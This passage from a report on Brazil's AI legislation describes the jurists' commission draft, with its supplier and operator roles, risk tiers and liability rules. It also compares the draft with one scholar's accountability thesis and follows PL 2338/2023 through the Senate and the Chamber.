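The draft had a little over 40 articles, and the full report ran to more than 900 pages. The draft divided those responsible for AI into suppliers, who develop a system, and operators, who use one in their work. Mendes explained that the commission avoided the word "user" because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer.

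Anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, would have the right to know in advance that they were dealing with AI, to obtain an explanation of a decision, and to contest it if it had legal effects or significantly affected their interests. They would also have rights to human participation in decisions, non-discrimination and privacy.

Other duties depended on risk. Before putting a system on the market, the supplier would check whether its purpose was on the list of high-risk uses. The draft also made liability depend on the result of this check, as the table shows. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove the harm and its cause but not that the company was careless.

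| Risk | Systems | Main consequence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour; exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability; general social scoring by public authorities | Banned | Strict |
| High | Among others, recruitment, education, credit assessment, essential services, justice, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, criminal investigation and border control | Allowed, with extra governance duties | Strict |
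| Other | All remaining systems | Basic duties, mainly on transparency | Fault presumed unless the company proves otherwise |

If a company used software to filter job applications, the company would be the operator and the software firm would be the supplier. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the system would need documentation, automatic records of its operation, reliability tests and measures against discriminatory data. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and contest the result. If the system had unlawfully discriminated, both firms would be liable according to their share in the harm, and the applicant would not have to prove that either was at fault. In consumer cases, the stricter rules of the Consumer Defence Code would still apply.

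These liability rules differed clearly from PL 21/2020, which generally required fault for compensation. Experts at the hearings had firmly criticised that approach, as Mendes reported in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She also found that they broadly agreed that principles alone were not enough and that developers needed concrete obligations.

Public bodies would have extra duties, such as holding consultations before they adopted high-risk systems and publishing their assessments. Police could use real-time biometric identification, such as facial recognition, only if a separate federal law allowed it and set conditions. An authority chosen by the executive branch would receive impact reports, update the list of high-risk systems and impose penalties. It could also authorise regulatory sandboxes and approve codes of good practice written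 by companies or industries.

A fixed list makes it easier for a company to know its duties, which is why Mendes defended it. But a dangerous new use escapes the stricter duties until the authority adds it to the list. The supplier also makes the first classification and has a reason to choose the cheaper category, so accurate classification depends largely on whether the authority checks.

On the question Sombra had raised in April, the commission preferred a central authority to Gallindo's plan to let existing agencies lead. Mendes said impact reports had to go to someone and that central governance was essential for legal certainty.

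### The draft and his thesis

In Sombra's thesis, accountability consists of protection, proof and liability. The draft has a counterpart to each, with governance duties for protection, documentation and testing requirements for proof, and rules on liability. Its provision on codes of practice is also close to the co-regulation he preferred.

In other respects the draft is further from Sombra's thesis. He wanted room for rules made outside the state and objected to Brazil's copying of European law. The draft is a general statute with prohibitions, individual rights and a central regulator. Its risk categories resemble those of the EU's proposed AI Act, which Cueva had discussed at the opening meeting and several speakers cited at the hearings.

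The similarities don't show that Sombra influenced the text, because the draft would probably have contained much the same duties without him. Accountability was part of the commission's fourth theme from the beginning, and on the first day Cueva named it as one of the principles that already had broad agreement. The LGPD also includes it, and Mendes cited that law as the model for the codes of practice. Bioni, who coordinated a subgroup, had written a book on accountability.

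### From the draft to PL 2338/2023

Pacheco turned the commission's draft into his own bill in May 2023. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) set out general national rules for developing and using AI, to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. From then on, senators controlled the text, and the jurists' commission no longer existed.

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee of senators to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. Its rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, who had opened the jurists' first meeting. Gomes's report also dealt with newer proposals, including a 2024 bill on AI systems that assist doctors, lawyers and judges. The Senate approved a substitute text on 10 December 2024, two years after the jurists had finished.

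That version dealt more fully with the problem of overlapping regulators by providing for a national system in which the ANPD would coordinate and sectoral agencies would keep responsibility for AI in their own fields. This was closer to what Gallindo had requested than the 2022 draft was, though there is no sign that the exchange with Sombra led to it. Sombra made all his statements to the commission before Pacheco filed the bill, so they do not show his view of the Senate's changes.

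The bill then went to a special committee in the Chamber of Deputies. If the Chamber amends a Senate bill, the bill must return to the Senate before it can go to the president for signature. In August 2025, FIEMG, the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, published a guide to the bill for companies and warned that the text could still change (FIEMG, 2025). The special committee held its own public hearings that year. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) examined them in October.
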